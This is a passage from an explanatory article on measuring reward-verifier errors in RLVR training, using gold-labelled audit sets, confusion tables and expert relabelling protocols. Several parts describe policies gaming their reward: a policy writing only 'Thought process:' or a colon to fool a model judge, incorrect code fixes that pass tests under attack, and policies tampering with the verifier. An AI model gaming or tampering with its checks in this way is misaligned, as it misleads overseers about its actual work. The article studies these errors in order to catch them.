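# Building gold-labelled audit sets to measure errors in reward verifiers

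## What is a gold-labelled audit set?

A gold-labelled audit set is a collection of AI model outputs, each judged correct or incorrect twice. One judgment comes from an automatic grader, called the verifier. The other, the gold label, comes from a source the auditors have more reason to trust, such as an expert who reads the output or a much larger test suite. Comparing the two gives an estimate of how often the verifier accepts incorrect outputs and how often it rejects correct ones. Audit sets matter most when the verifier's judgments are used as the reward for training a language model, which is now a standard method, because the verifier's errors then affect what the model learns.

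### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something and receives a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check supplies the score. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, the name comes from the training recipe of the Tülu 3 models, and DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular. The reward takes little computation, and nobody has to grade anything by hand.

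In each round of training, the model, called the policy, receives a problem and samples several answers, say eight. The verifier checks each answer against an answer key or a suite of tests and returns 1 for accept or 0 for reject. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier accepts three of the eight answers, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each accepted answer scores about +1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77. The algorithm raises the probability of answers with positive scores and lowers that of answers with negative scores.

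Correctness appears nowhere in that arithmetic. If one of the three accepted answers is wrong, it gets the same +1.29 as the two right ones, and a correct answer that the verifier rejected gets the same −0.77 as the bad ones. (How much this harms the finished model varies a great deal with the kind of error.)

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that monitoring a training run cannot, in general, reveal the verifier's errors. Their argument assumes a verifier that accepts every correct answer, so that only accepted answers are in doubt. They compare two worlds with the same problems, policy and verifier. Every accepted answer is correct in the first world, but some are wrong in the second. The verifier returns identical verdicts in both, so the complete training record, including the rewards and gradients, has the same distribution in both, and no monitor can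 distinguish the two worlds from that record alone. This is a worst-case result, since it allows correctness to be anything that fits the verdicts. A person who opens the log and finds an accepted answer consisting of one punctuation mark can tell that it is wrong, but only by using a judgment from outside the record, and a gold label is a judgment of this kind.

### Three kinds of verifier

Answer checkers extract the final answer from an output, tidy its format and test whether it equals the answer in the key. Their most common error is rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a checker rejected an angle of 45° because the key had π/4. The paper tested three common checkers on mathematics problems answered by a strong open model of the time. The checkers were almost never wrong when they accepted an answer, but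 they accepted only 78% to 95% of the correct answers, depending on the checker and the problem set. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) traced 93% of one checker's wrongful rejections to trivial differences in whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. It also found that a checker with a tolerance of one part in ten thousand wrongly accepts 10,001 when the key has 10,000.

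A test suite accepts any program that passes its tests, so it misses errors the tests don't cover. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined the data behind an open coding agent, which included only software fixes that had passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these fixes alongside the reference fix for the same task. In a review, a language model judged 60 of them wrong. One produced a registry that loaded 400 lexers (components that split source code into tokens) instead of 589.

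Model judges are language models that compare an output with a reference answer and reply yes or no, where a yes earns a reward of 1. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in these judges when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only phrases such as "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting. On one set of general questions, this judge accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time and a lone colon 49% of the time. The stronger commercial models in the same test did far better, but all of them were fooled at least sometimes. Claude 4 accepted the phrase that fooled it most often on about 4% of the questions.

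### The two-by-two table

Suppose a policy has produced 1,000 outputs, and suppose for the moment that their true status is known. The numbers are hypothetical.

| | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | 540 | 20 | 560 |
| **Verifier rejects** | 60 | 380 | 440 |
| **Total** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The verifier's mistakes are in two of the four cells. The 20 wrong outputs it accepts are false positives, and the 60 correct outputs it rejects are false negatives.

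- **Recall** is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts: 540 of 600, or 90%.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts: 20 of 400, or 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of accepted outputs that are correct: 540 of 560, or 96.4%.
- **Prevalence** is the share of all outputs that are correct: 600 of 1,000, or 60%. It describes the policy and the problems more than the verifier.

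The false-positive rate and precision both involve the same 20 wrongly accepted outputs, and people often confuse them. The false-positive rate divides the 20 by all wrong outputs. One minus precision divides them by all accepted outputs, which here gives 3.6%. Published names don't reliably show which of the two was computed, so readers need to check the denominator each time. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to find counterexamples to false theorems and reports a "false-accept rate" of 2.0%. One of the authors judged 177 of the verifier's decisions and upheld 99 of the 101 acceptances. The reported rate is 2 out of 101, which is one minus precision.

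### The vocabulary of diagnostic testing

The statistics of audit sets come largely from medicine, where the same table describes a diagnostic test. The test being studied is called the index test, and the trusted procedure that settles whether the patient has the disease is called the reference standard. In an example from *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021), the index test is a heart scan and the reference standard is coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries. In an audit of a verifier, the verifier is the index test and the gold label is the reference standard.

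In medical testing terms, recall is sensitivity, precision is positive predictive value, and one minus the false-positive rate is specificity, which is 95% in the table. Awkwardly, a correct output corresponds to a patient who has the disease. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) already reports sensitivity and false-positive rate in the same senses for language models that judged other models' answers to multiple-choice questions.

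### Labelling only what the verifier accepts

Measuring recall and the false-positive rate requires gold labels for rejected outputs as well as accepted ones. Because gold labels are expensive, auditors might label only the accepted outputs, which are the ones that earned a reward. In the example, they would find that 540 of the 560 accepted outputs are correct, which gives the precision. But recall could be anywhere from 55% (540 out of 980), if all 440 rejected outputs are correct, to 100% (540 out of 540), if none are. The false-positive rate also depends on how many rejected outputs are incorrect, and could be anywhere from 4.3% to 100%.

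Rajan's coding data has this limitation because it excludes fixes that failed their tests. It can be used to find wrong fixes that passed, but not correct fixes that failed. There are many such fixes. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, which found that at least 59.4% of the tasks had tests that reject correct solutions.

Labelling a sample of the rejected outputs helps only if the calculation accounts for the sampling rate. Suppose auditors label all 560 accepted outputs and find 540 correct and 20 wrong. They also label a random tenth of the rejected outputs, 44 in all, and find 6 correct and 38 wrong. Pooling these counts without weighting them gives a recall of 540 out of 546, or 98.9%, and a false-positive rate of 20 out of 58, or 34.5%. But each labelled rejection represents ten, so the 6 and the 38 should be multiplied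 by ten. This restores the true table, with a recall of 540 out of 600, or 90%, and a false-positive rate of 20 out of 400, or 5%.

Medical researchers call this verification bias, and it can be large. Doctors may order angiography, the reference standard, partly based on the heart scan, so patients with a clear scan are less likely to receive it. In one study that Pavlou and colleagues describe, correcting for this bias lowered the scan's sensitivity from 98% to 65% and raised its specificity from 13% to 67%. The audit by Zouak and colleagues did include 76 rejected outputs, and the expert agreed with 74 of the rejections. Recall on the sample was 99 out of 101, but the auditors sampled accepted and rejected outputs separately, so calculating recall for all of the policy's outputs also requires the share that the verifier accepts in ordinary use.

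### Why precision moves with prevalence

Recall uses only the column of correct outputs, and the false-positive rate only the column of wrong ones. Changing the size of a column need not change the proportions inside it. Precision runs along a row and mixes the two columns, so it depends on their relative size:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

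With the figures above, precision is 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.02), or 96.4%. On harder problems, where the policy gets only 200 of 1,000 right, the same verifier accepts 180 of the 200 correct outputs and 40 of the 800 wrong ones, so precision falls to 81.8%. If the policy improves until 900 of 1,000 are right, the unchanged verifier accepts 810 correct outputs and 5 wrong ones, and precision is 99.4%.

In an audit, precision therefore depends on the mix of correct and wrong outputs in the set. Auditors who assemble 500 of each because a balanced set is convenient fix the prevalence at 50%, and that choice partly determines the precision they measure. Pavlou and colleagues likewise point out that medical studies cannot measure predictive values directly if they recruit sick and healthy people separately.

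The two rates are steadier than precision only if the outputs within each column stay alike, and often they do not. Huang and colleagues found that answer checkers had lower recall on the outputs of stronger models than on those of weaker ones, and that the recall of all three checkers dropped below 60% on general science questions. A rate measured on easy arithmetic may therefore not carry over to those questions, even though its formula leaves out prevalence.

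### Gold labels have errors of their own

So far we have assumed that the true status in the table's columns is known. A real audit has only gold labels, and the usual calculation treats them as perfect and counts every disagreement as a verifier error. Pavlou and colleagues note that few reference standards separate the sick from the healthy without error. Error-free standards are also rare for programs and proofs.

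Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, shows how inaccurate a respectable reference can be. The verifier was the original test suite of MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. The reference was MBPP+, which has about 105 tests per exercise. During training, 2,821 programs passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. Zhang checked each one under written rules that a human adjudicator had signed, and could confirm only 1,342 (47.6%) as false positives, meaning programs that passed the original tests but were actually wrong. The rest included correct programs that the extra tests rejected, programs that failed on inputs the exercise did not allow, and programs that hit time limits. The confirmed share was 68.8% under the first version of the rules and fell as later versions covered more faults in the tests, so the 47.6% figure is also somewhat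 uncertain.

Other references are more reliable. Huang and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to produce gold labels for 8,000 outputs and compared its judgments with those of two people on 1,000 outputs. Agreement was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect. That is high by most standards, but verifier errors can be rare too. If 2% of 1,000 gold labels are wrong, that makes 20 errors, as many as the number of wrong outputs accepted by the verifier in the table. Errors in the gold labels tend to make the verifier look worse than it is if they are independent of its own errors, but can make it look better if both are wrong on the same outputs.

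## What should the gold label say?

Whether a gold label is right depends on the definition of "correct", so auditors need to write that definition down before labelling starts. Gupta and Joshi observe that the reward a designer intends is "already a choice". If the reward should reflect valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

The choice of gold label changes the measured error rates even when every verdict stays the same. In the running example, suppose the verifier reads only final answers, 600 of the 1,000 outputs end in the right one, and 60 of those 600 got there by invalid reasoning. Suppose the verifier accepted 54 of those 60. The false-positive rate is still 5% if the gold labels are based on final answers. If they are based on reasoning, the 60 outputs count as wrong, bringing the total to 460 wrong outputs, of which the verifier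 accepted 74. The false-positive rate rises to 16.1% and precision falls from 96.4% to 86.8%, while recall stays at 90%.

### The answer or the reasoning

A definition that covers reasoning should also specify how serious a flaw must be for a proof to count as incorrect. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reviewed cases in which model verifiers rejected proofs that the dataset had marked correct. With GPT-5 mini and stronger models, most of the objections were to real, critical errors that the original annotation had missed. Others were to typos or easily fixed slips, and the paper acknowledges that whether these make a proof incorrect depends on subjective criteria.

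The grading scale also affects the measured error rate. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a panel of model judges disagreed with the human grader on 121 of 1,000 proofs. In 45 of these, the judges passed a proof that the human had failed. The human had given 32 of the 45 a grade of 4 or 5, but the judges could only give 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round these proofs down to 1 or up to 6, which was a pass. Much of the false-positive count therefore comes from the scale.

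### The answer as written or as derived

A policy sometimes works out the right result and then gives a different final answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, told their annotators to mark such outputs wrong. That seems the better rule for a reward, since anyone who used the final answer would be misled. The rule also affects some verifiers more than others. Li and colleagues gave each verifier either the extracted final answer or the whole response, and only a verifier that reads the whole response can accept an output because the right result appears in the derivation.

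The benchmark pairs 3,989 university-level or competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology with one model's responses. The annotators' other rules mostly concern which differences to ignore. Annotators overlook capitalization, spelling and punctuation, and they accept equivalent expressions in symbols or words. In physics they check units and conversions. In chemistry they treat "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same answer, and in biology they accept both everyday and Latin names if they are accurate. One physics question asks for a particle's path. The reference answer is y = (2/3)x − 20/3, and the response gives x = (3/2)y + 10, which describes the same line.

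Two annotators judged each output, and an independent reviewer checked their work. Hard cases went to a standards team, which settled them by discussion and added typical ones to the guidelines. Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.88 to 0.92.

This procedure is careful but has a few gaps. The guidelines grew during annotation, so an early output may have a label that the final rules would not give it. The revisions to Zhang's rules showed that this can matter a lot. Auditors can avoid the problem by recording the version of the rules with each label and relabelling after a change. The listed criteria are also less clear about the reverse case, an invalid derivation that ends in the right answer. Finally, the label records whether a response is consistent with the reference answer. Graduate-level reviewers checked the references beforehand, but if they missed an error, a verifier that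 agrees with the wrong reference is scored as correct.

### The task as stated or as its author meant it

Many disputes come from unwritten task instructions. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which are not equivalent in an exact computation, but an applied problem that expects a rounded value of π can accept either. Sometimes the wording of a task makes a mathematically equal answer wrong. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts an equivalent but unsimplified expression as an error when the task was to simplify.

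*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) gives an example from outside mathematics. Its verifier, Sauron, checks work against a rubric, a list of written criteria. One criterion required a report to state debt payments of $2,040.00. The report listed payments of $1,470.00 and $570.00, and Sauron marked the criterion as met because they add up to that total. The reference label was "unmet". The criterion didn't specify whether the total itself had to appear. Software tasks have the same problem when a description omits behaviour that the tests check.

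Annotators can follow the literal wording of a task or a written account of what they think it intends. If each annotator interprets the intent without recording it, nobody else can reproduce the labels. The definition of a correct label should also cover answer forms that a verifier does not claim to handle, including whether rejecting them counts as an error.

### The unit of judgment

Suppose the 1,000 outputs in the example are ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. The 20 false positives could fall on 20 different tasks or on two. The rate per output is 5% either way, but the share of tasks with at least one false positive is 20% in the first case and 2% in the second. Published figures use both units. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack that, for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests. This is a rate per task under deliberate attack,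 so it doesn't directly estimate how many of an ordinary policy's outputs are false positives.

Error rates measured on smaller units can make a verifier look more reliable than it is. If one of a suite's ten assertions checks for a wrong value, 90% of the assertions are sound, yet the suite rejects every correct program. Similarly, a judge that is right on 98% of a rubric's 20 criteria gets all 20 right on only 67% of outputs, if its errors are independent. When the reward depends on the whole output, the output is the natural unit for the headline rates, and labels on single assertions or criteria help find the fault.

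### Where an error can enter

A policy can correctly answer 45° and still receive a reward of 0 for several reasons. The answer key may be wrong, or the program that extracts the final answer may have picked up a number from an earlier line. The checker may also have failed to match 45° with π/4, as happened with the checker that Huang and colleagues describe. Each fault needs a different repair, but comparing a single label of "correct" with the verifier's rejection records all three as the same false negative.

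Gupta and Joshi sort verifier errors by where they enter: the reference; the extraction and configuration; the checker, test suite or judge itself; and access that lets the policy tamper with the verifier or its environment. According to their survey, wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and the method of extracting answers can by itself shift scores on a common mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points.

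Rubrics can fail even when the judge applies them perfectly, because the criteria may not describe good work. In one study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, a weak judge wrongly credited more and more criteria as training went on. A strong judge showed no such trend, yet judges working without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. An audit that checks only whether the judge followed the rubric would miss this problem.

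The remedy is to label the parts separately. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for the problem, reference answer and reference reasoning of all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many disciplines. They accepted only 668 questions unchanged and repaired another 1,143. After the repairs, the accuracy of eight models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions that had a faulty problem or answer. Some of that rise may come from clearer wording, so it does not show how many right answers the old key rejected. An audit of a verifier can also label the parts separately by storing the gold label, the extracted answer and a judgment of the reference for each output.

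### A review of 80 disagreements

A single label doesn't explain why a verifier disagrees with it. Zhao, Shi and Shi tested AutoVerifier, which combines fixed rules with a language model, on four benchmarks (one is also called VerifyBench but is a different dataset). They then took 20 cases from each benchmark in which the verifier disagreed with the benchmark's label. For each case, they read the question, reference and response, and attributed the disagreement to one of four causes: a true verifier error, an ambiguous or underspecified reference, several valid answers, or a likely mistake in the label or reference. Another author reviewed each choice.

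They found 27 true verifier errors. The other 53 cases, about two thirds, belonged to the remaining three categories combined.

The accuracy figures in the paper imply about 585 disagreements among 8,295 outputs, an apparent error rate of 7.1%. If 27 in 80 of those disagreements were true errors, the rate would be roughly 2.4%. This estimate is rough because the sample took equal numbers from benchmarks of unequal size, and it is probably too low. The reviewers had built the verifier, and they could see its verdict and the benchmark's label as they judged. They also reviewed only disagreements, which can rule out apparent errors but cannot reveal new ones. The verifier and the benchmark may both be wrong in some of the roughly 7,700 cases where they agreed.

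Reviews of fact-checking systems suggest the same conclusion. *MERMAID* (2026) examined all 166 disagreements between a model and three datasets, and confirmed the dataset's label in only about a third of them. In *DeepFact* (2026), 32 of 36 disagreements on one benchmark looked like annotation noise.

### The case for "undetermined"

Some of those cases have no correct label. In *MERMAID*, 12.3% to 15.9% of the disagreements stayed uncertain after manual review, often because the claim lacked a timeframe or a definition. If auditors force a yes or no on such a case, the label will look as reliable as any other. They should therefore allow a third gold label, "undetermined", for outputs that the written definition and the available evidence do not settle.

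Annotators could use the "uncertain" label to skip hard work. Zhai and colleagues guard against this by recording the source of uncertainty and the kind of expertise needed to resolve it for each of their 689 uncertain questions. These notes also separate questions that a specialist could settle from those that are ambiguous and need rewriting.

The label should stay narrow. Liu and colleagues put about 7% of their test set in a third category, "invalid", which mixes ambiguous questions and wrong keys with responses that broke off, repeated themselves or refused to answer. A response that breaks off before giving an answer is wrong under most definitions, not undetermined. Liu and colleagues also removed numerical answers with unclear tolerances from the test set, which makes the remaining labels cleaner but the set less like the outputs a verifier grades in training.

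Forced choices can even lead auditors to pick the wrong verifier. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared five commercial models as judges of toxic language. When a rater finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable but may tick only one, the tick partly reflects how that rater breaks ties, and a judge can score well by breaking ties the same way. The judge chosen by the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. Toxicity is more contestable than most mathematics answers, so the effect is likely to be smaller in mathematics. Mathematics audits can still easily adopt the same remedy, which is to let annotators tick every label they find reasonable or to add a "maybe" option.

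### Bounding the error rate

Suppose annotators return to the 1,000 outputs and cannot settle 50 of them. The verifier accepted 30 of the 50 and rejected 20.

| | Correct | Wrong | Undetermined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | 520 | 10 | 30 | 560 |
| **Verifier rejects** | 50 | 370 | 20 | 440 |

The error rates now depend on what the auditors do with the 50.

| Treatment of the 50 | False-positive rate | Recall |
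|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 10/380 = 2.6% | 520/570 = 91.2% |
| Call them all correct | 10/380 = 2.6% | 550/620 = 88.7% |
| Call them all wrong | 40/430 = 9.3% | 520/570 = 91.2% |
| Assume the verifier was right on every one | 10/400 = 2.5% | 550/600 = 91.7% |
| Assume the verifier was wrong on every one | 40/410 = 9.8% | 520/590 = 88.1% |

Only 5% of the outputs are undetermined, yet the false-positive rate can nearly quadruple, because so few accepted outputs are known to be wrong. Leaving the 50 out gives a figure close to the most flattering one possible. The last two rows are the true extremes: however anyone later rules on the 50, the false-positive rate will lie between 2.5% and 9.8%, and recall between 88.1% and 91.7%. Calling everything correct or everything wrong does not reach those limits. The original table, with its 5% and 90%, is one possible ruling among many. (These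 bounds leave out sampling error, which widens the range further.)

The bounds also show which outputs an expert should review first. If the expert settles the 30 accepted outputs and finds 20 correct and 10 wrong, the false-positive rate must lie between 4.9% and 5.1%, whatever the correct labels are for the 20 rejected outputs. Recall would still range from 88.5% to 91.5%, and the expert would have to settle the rejected outputs to narrow that range.

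### When the verifier returns no verdict

A verifier can also fail to reach a decision because it times out, crashes or writes something that the training code cannot parse. Sauron twice ran out of its investigation budget and returned "unmet" on criteria that the reference marked as met. In the data, these verdicts look like rejections reached after a full investigation.

Li and colleagues found an extreme case of this. When they limited verifiers to eight tokens of output, several reasoning models produced no valid judgments, and the results table shows a dash for them. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, one of those models, Qwen3-14B, reached 91% accuracy. If the benchmark had counted a missing judgment as a rejection, the models with no valid judgments would have scored 55% accuracy with no false positives, because 55% of the outputs being judged were wrong.

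In training, a missing verdict usually gets a reward of 0, so it has the same effect on the policy as a rejection. Auditors therefore need two recall figures, one that counts missing verdicts as rejections and one that excludes them. Suppose 15 of the 60 false negatives in the original table were timeouts. Recall is 540 out of 600, or 90%, with the timeouts included, and 540 out of 585, or 92.3%, without them. Gupta and Joshi recommend also publishing the rate of invalid responses. A longer time limit may recover the 15 timeouts, but fixing the other 45 false negatives requires repairing the key, the extractor or the checker.

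## How do experts relabel graded outputs?

Subject experts apply a written definition of "correct" to outputs that the verifier has already judged. In a sound protocol, auditors sample both accepted and rejected outputs, hide the verifier's verdicts and train the annotators on the rules. At least two annotators then label each output independently and give concrete evidence for each label. Another expert settles their disagreements, and everyone records their reasons. Published audits often omit one or more of these steps, which limits what readers can conclude from their figures.

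### Drawing the sample and hiding the verdict

Auditors can sample more heavily from the groups where they expect errors if they use the weighting described earlier. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) reports an example from CyberGym, a benchmark in which AI agents reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Language models had checked the benchmark's tasks for inconsistent materials, and two rounds of labelling agreed on 1,400 tasks. Human reviewers rechecked 90 of these, oversampling the categories where the models had reported an inconsistency. They found two wrong labels, or 2.2% of the 90. Both came from a category of 149 tasks, of which the reviewers had checked 25. The weighted estimate is therefore 149/1,400 × 2/25, or 0.85%, which is about 12 wrong labels among the 1,400.

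The reviewers found no errors among the 40 sampled tasks that the models had called consistent. This doesn't rule out a true error rate of 7%, which would still produce no errors in a sample of 40 about one time in twenty.

Leaving the grader's verdict off the form is not enough to keep it from swaying annotators, because they may learn it in other ways. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a review of 296 AI-written fixes for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change.) METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers of three open-source projects and did not tell them who or what had written each fix. Because the maintainers could not run the tests themselves, METR told them that the fixes had passed an automated grader, so they knew the verdict on every fix in the main study. To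 hide the verdict, auditors need to mix accepted and rejected outputs in random order and remove test logs and scores from the files.

### Training annotators and combining their labels

SWE-bench Verified came from a large labelling campaign. Each task gives a model a code repository and a problem description, and hidden tests accept or reject the model's fix. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company's engineers first labelled 50 tasks from the original SWE-bench to a high degree of confidence, then used them to test prospective annotators. The campaign involved 93 Python developers, who did not need to know a project's code in advance but had time to study it.

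To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had developers label tasks rather than outputs. Three developers separately rated each of 1,699 tasks on whether its description was clear enough and whether its tests might reject valid fixes. The ratings ran from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 meant a severe fault. OpenAI kept the worst of the three ratings, so a single developer could remove a task. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the screening removed 68.3% overall. OpenAI chose the benchmark's 500 tasks from the rest, keeping as many of the most time-consuming ones as it could.

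The rule for combining labels matters as much as the number of annotators. Suppose each of three developers independently notices a real fault 60% of the time and wrongly reports one in a sound task 10% of the time. If the worst rating counts, the panel misses a fault only when all three developers miss it, which happens 6.4% of the time, but it rejects a sound task whenever any of them reports a fault, which happens 27.1% of the time. If the majority decides, the panel misses 35.2% of real faults and rejects 2.8% of sound tasks.

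OpenAI acknowledged that its rule would remove too many tasks. That was acceptable because OpenAI wanted a clean benchmark and had more tasks than it needed. The same rule would distort gold labels, because if one objection were enough to label an output wrong, many correct outputs that the verifier accepted would look like false positives.

Auditors can accept the labels on which two annotators agree and send the rest to adjudication, where a more senior expert reads both arguments and decides. They should also keep the original labels, since the disagreements are useful evidence.

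### Evidence and reasons

An annotator who labels an output incorrect should be able to point to the fault, such as the first invalid step in a proof or an input for which a program gives the wrong result. No single fact like this can show that an output is correct, so an annotator who labels it correct should at least list the checks they made.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software tasks that followed SWE-bench Verified. Automated audits had flagged 200 of its 731 public tasks. For each claimed fault, an engineer recorded whether the claim held fully, partly or not at all, and cited the file and line that settled it. High-priority claims received a second independent review and then a third from the project team. The engineers rejected the claims about 45 tasks. For 26 of these, the rejected claim was that the instructions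 gave away the solution.

Recorded reasons also let later readers apply a different definition of "correct". The maintainers who reviewed fixes for METR either accepted each one or requested changes. When they requested changes, they recorded whether the main reason was that the fix did not work, broke other code, or was poorly written. They also noted how long the review took and how confident they were. METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those.

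The maintainers would not merge a third of the human fixes, but that does not mean they were all wrong. The maintainers judged style as well as function, and they rated about 85% of all the human fixes as at least four fifths of the way to an acceptable change. An audit that treated "would not merge" as "wrong" would count working but untidy code as a false positive. If the maintainers' reasons are recorded, auditors can count only the functional failures.

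An auditor who watches the error count grow may also be tempted to adjust the rules. In the study of leaky test suites, Zhang guarded against this by recording each decision on a signed card with a version number. The software could not total the confirmed errors until a person had signed the rules.

### Two later audits of software tasks

In February 2026, OpenAI returned to the benchmark that its developers had screened. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found 82 of the 138 tasks faulty, which is the 59.4% that Rajan cites. The tests required particular implementation details in 49 tasks and checked functions that the description never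 mentioned in 26, while the remaining 7 tasks had other faults.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents repeatedly inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task. They formed a judgment from the description, the tests and the reference fix before reading the filter's analysis, and escalated disagreements and doubtful cases. This review found 249 broken tasks.

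The 249 tasks make up 34.1% of the benchmark. This figure relies on the assumption that the filter missed no broken tasks, because the engineers did not review the 445 tasks it passed. It is also unclear how OpenAI combined the engineers' labels. "Not broken" was not the most common label for any of the 286 tasks, yet OpenAI counted only 249 as broken and did not explain why it excluded the other 37.

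OpenAI sorted most of the faults into four categories:

- **Over-strict tests** enforce a detail that the task leaves open. One SWE-bench Verified task asked for a tool to read Python type hints. Its tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so fixes without a function of that name failed.
- **Underspecified prompts** omit a requirement that the tests enforce. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
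- **Misleading prompts** point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. Dan and colleagues found a task whose description specified one type of input, while the test supplied another.
- **Low-coverage tests** leave part of the requested feature unchecked. Dan and colleagues found tests for a new cache that exercised only its error handling, so a cache that never stored anything would pass.

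Low-coverage tests cause false positives, and the other three faults mainly cause false negatives. The engineers and the agents differed most on low coverage, which was the most common label among the engineers for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% among the agents. Using only the agents' labels would therefore have revealed fewer of the faults that let incorrect work pass.

### Different totals for the same 731 tasks

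Other audits of SWE-Bench Pro have since reached very different totals of faulty tasks. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training software agents, removed 113 tasks, counting only faults for which a public audit had released task-level evidence. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models read the description and tests of every task. For 258 tasks, both models judged that the tests would reject some reasonable fix. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 tasks.

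Most of this spread comes from what each group counted. In 247 of the 480 tasks that Dan and colleagues changed or removed, the fault lay in the grading scripts or the software environment. Another 21 fell under "miscellaneous", mostly new wording that fixed no defect. That leaves 212 tasks, or 29%, with a fault in the instructions or the tests, which lies between OpenAI's two counts of 200 and 249. (Similar totals do not prove that the auditors picked the same tasks.)

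Dan and colleagues also tested rewritten task instructions by having someone solve the task from them, which is a stronger check than another reading. After one engineer rewrote the instructions, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, wrote a solution from the new text alone. The rewritten instructions went into the benchmark only if this solution passed the hidden tests. A passing solution shows that one competent reader could work out what the tests required, although another might read the text differently.

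### What one annotator can show

The counterexample audit by Zouak and colleagues is much smaller, but it examines individual outputs and a reward used in training. The verifier is a short program written for each theorem. The only annotator was an author with graduate training in the relevant mathematics, who judged the outputs independently of the verifier. These judgments overturned two acceptances and two rejections among the verifier's 177 verdicts.

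Experts overturned four verdicts, two acceptances and two rejections. One accepted counterexample satisfied the theorem's hypotheses but did not contradict its conclusion, and the other relied on a malformed construction. One rejected counterexample was valid, but the prompt had shown the policy the name Matrix where the program needed sympy.Matrix. In the other rejection, the supposedly false theorem was true, and the policy had correctly declined to give a counterexample.

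A single expert can show that errors exist, trace some of their causes and estimate roughly how common they are. Accounting only for sampling error, two wrong acceptances in 101 give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 6.9%, and two wrong rejections in 76 give about 0.7% to 9.1%.

They do not cover the annotator's mistakes, which a single set of labels cannot measure and which could be as numerous as the four verifier errors. Zouak and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot report agreement between annotators. They also say they traced no disputed case to a faulty verifier program. That is hard to reconcile with the program that accepted a counterexample that did not contradict the conclusion, and a second expert might have questioned it.

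The written definition also needed more detail. The annotator upheld several rejections where the mathematics was right and only the Python was wrong, including some with the same Matrix mistake. If the gold label covers only the mathematics, those are false negatives, and the verifier's recall is lower than the audit's estimate. Only 9 of the 76 rejections have written comments, so readers can't tell from the released notes how many such cases there were.

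### Checking every verdict

In *LazyMem*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three experts review all 5,068 of a language model's verdicts instead of a sample, and a majority vote decided each one. LazyMem helps an AI agent find relevant facts in long past conversations. The language model had judged answers from LazyMem and other systems against reference answers on two sets of questions.

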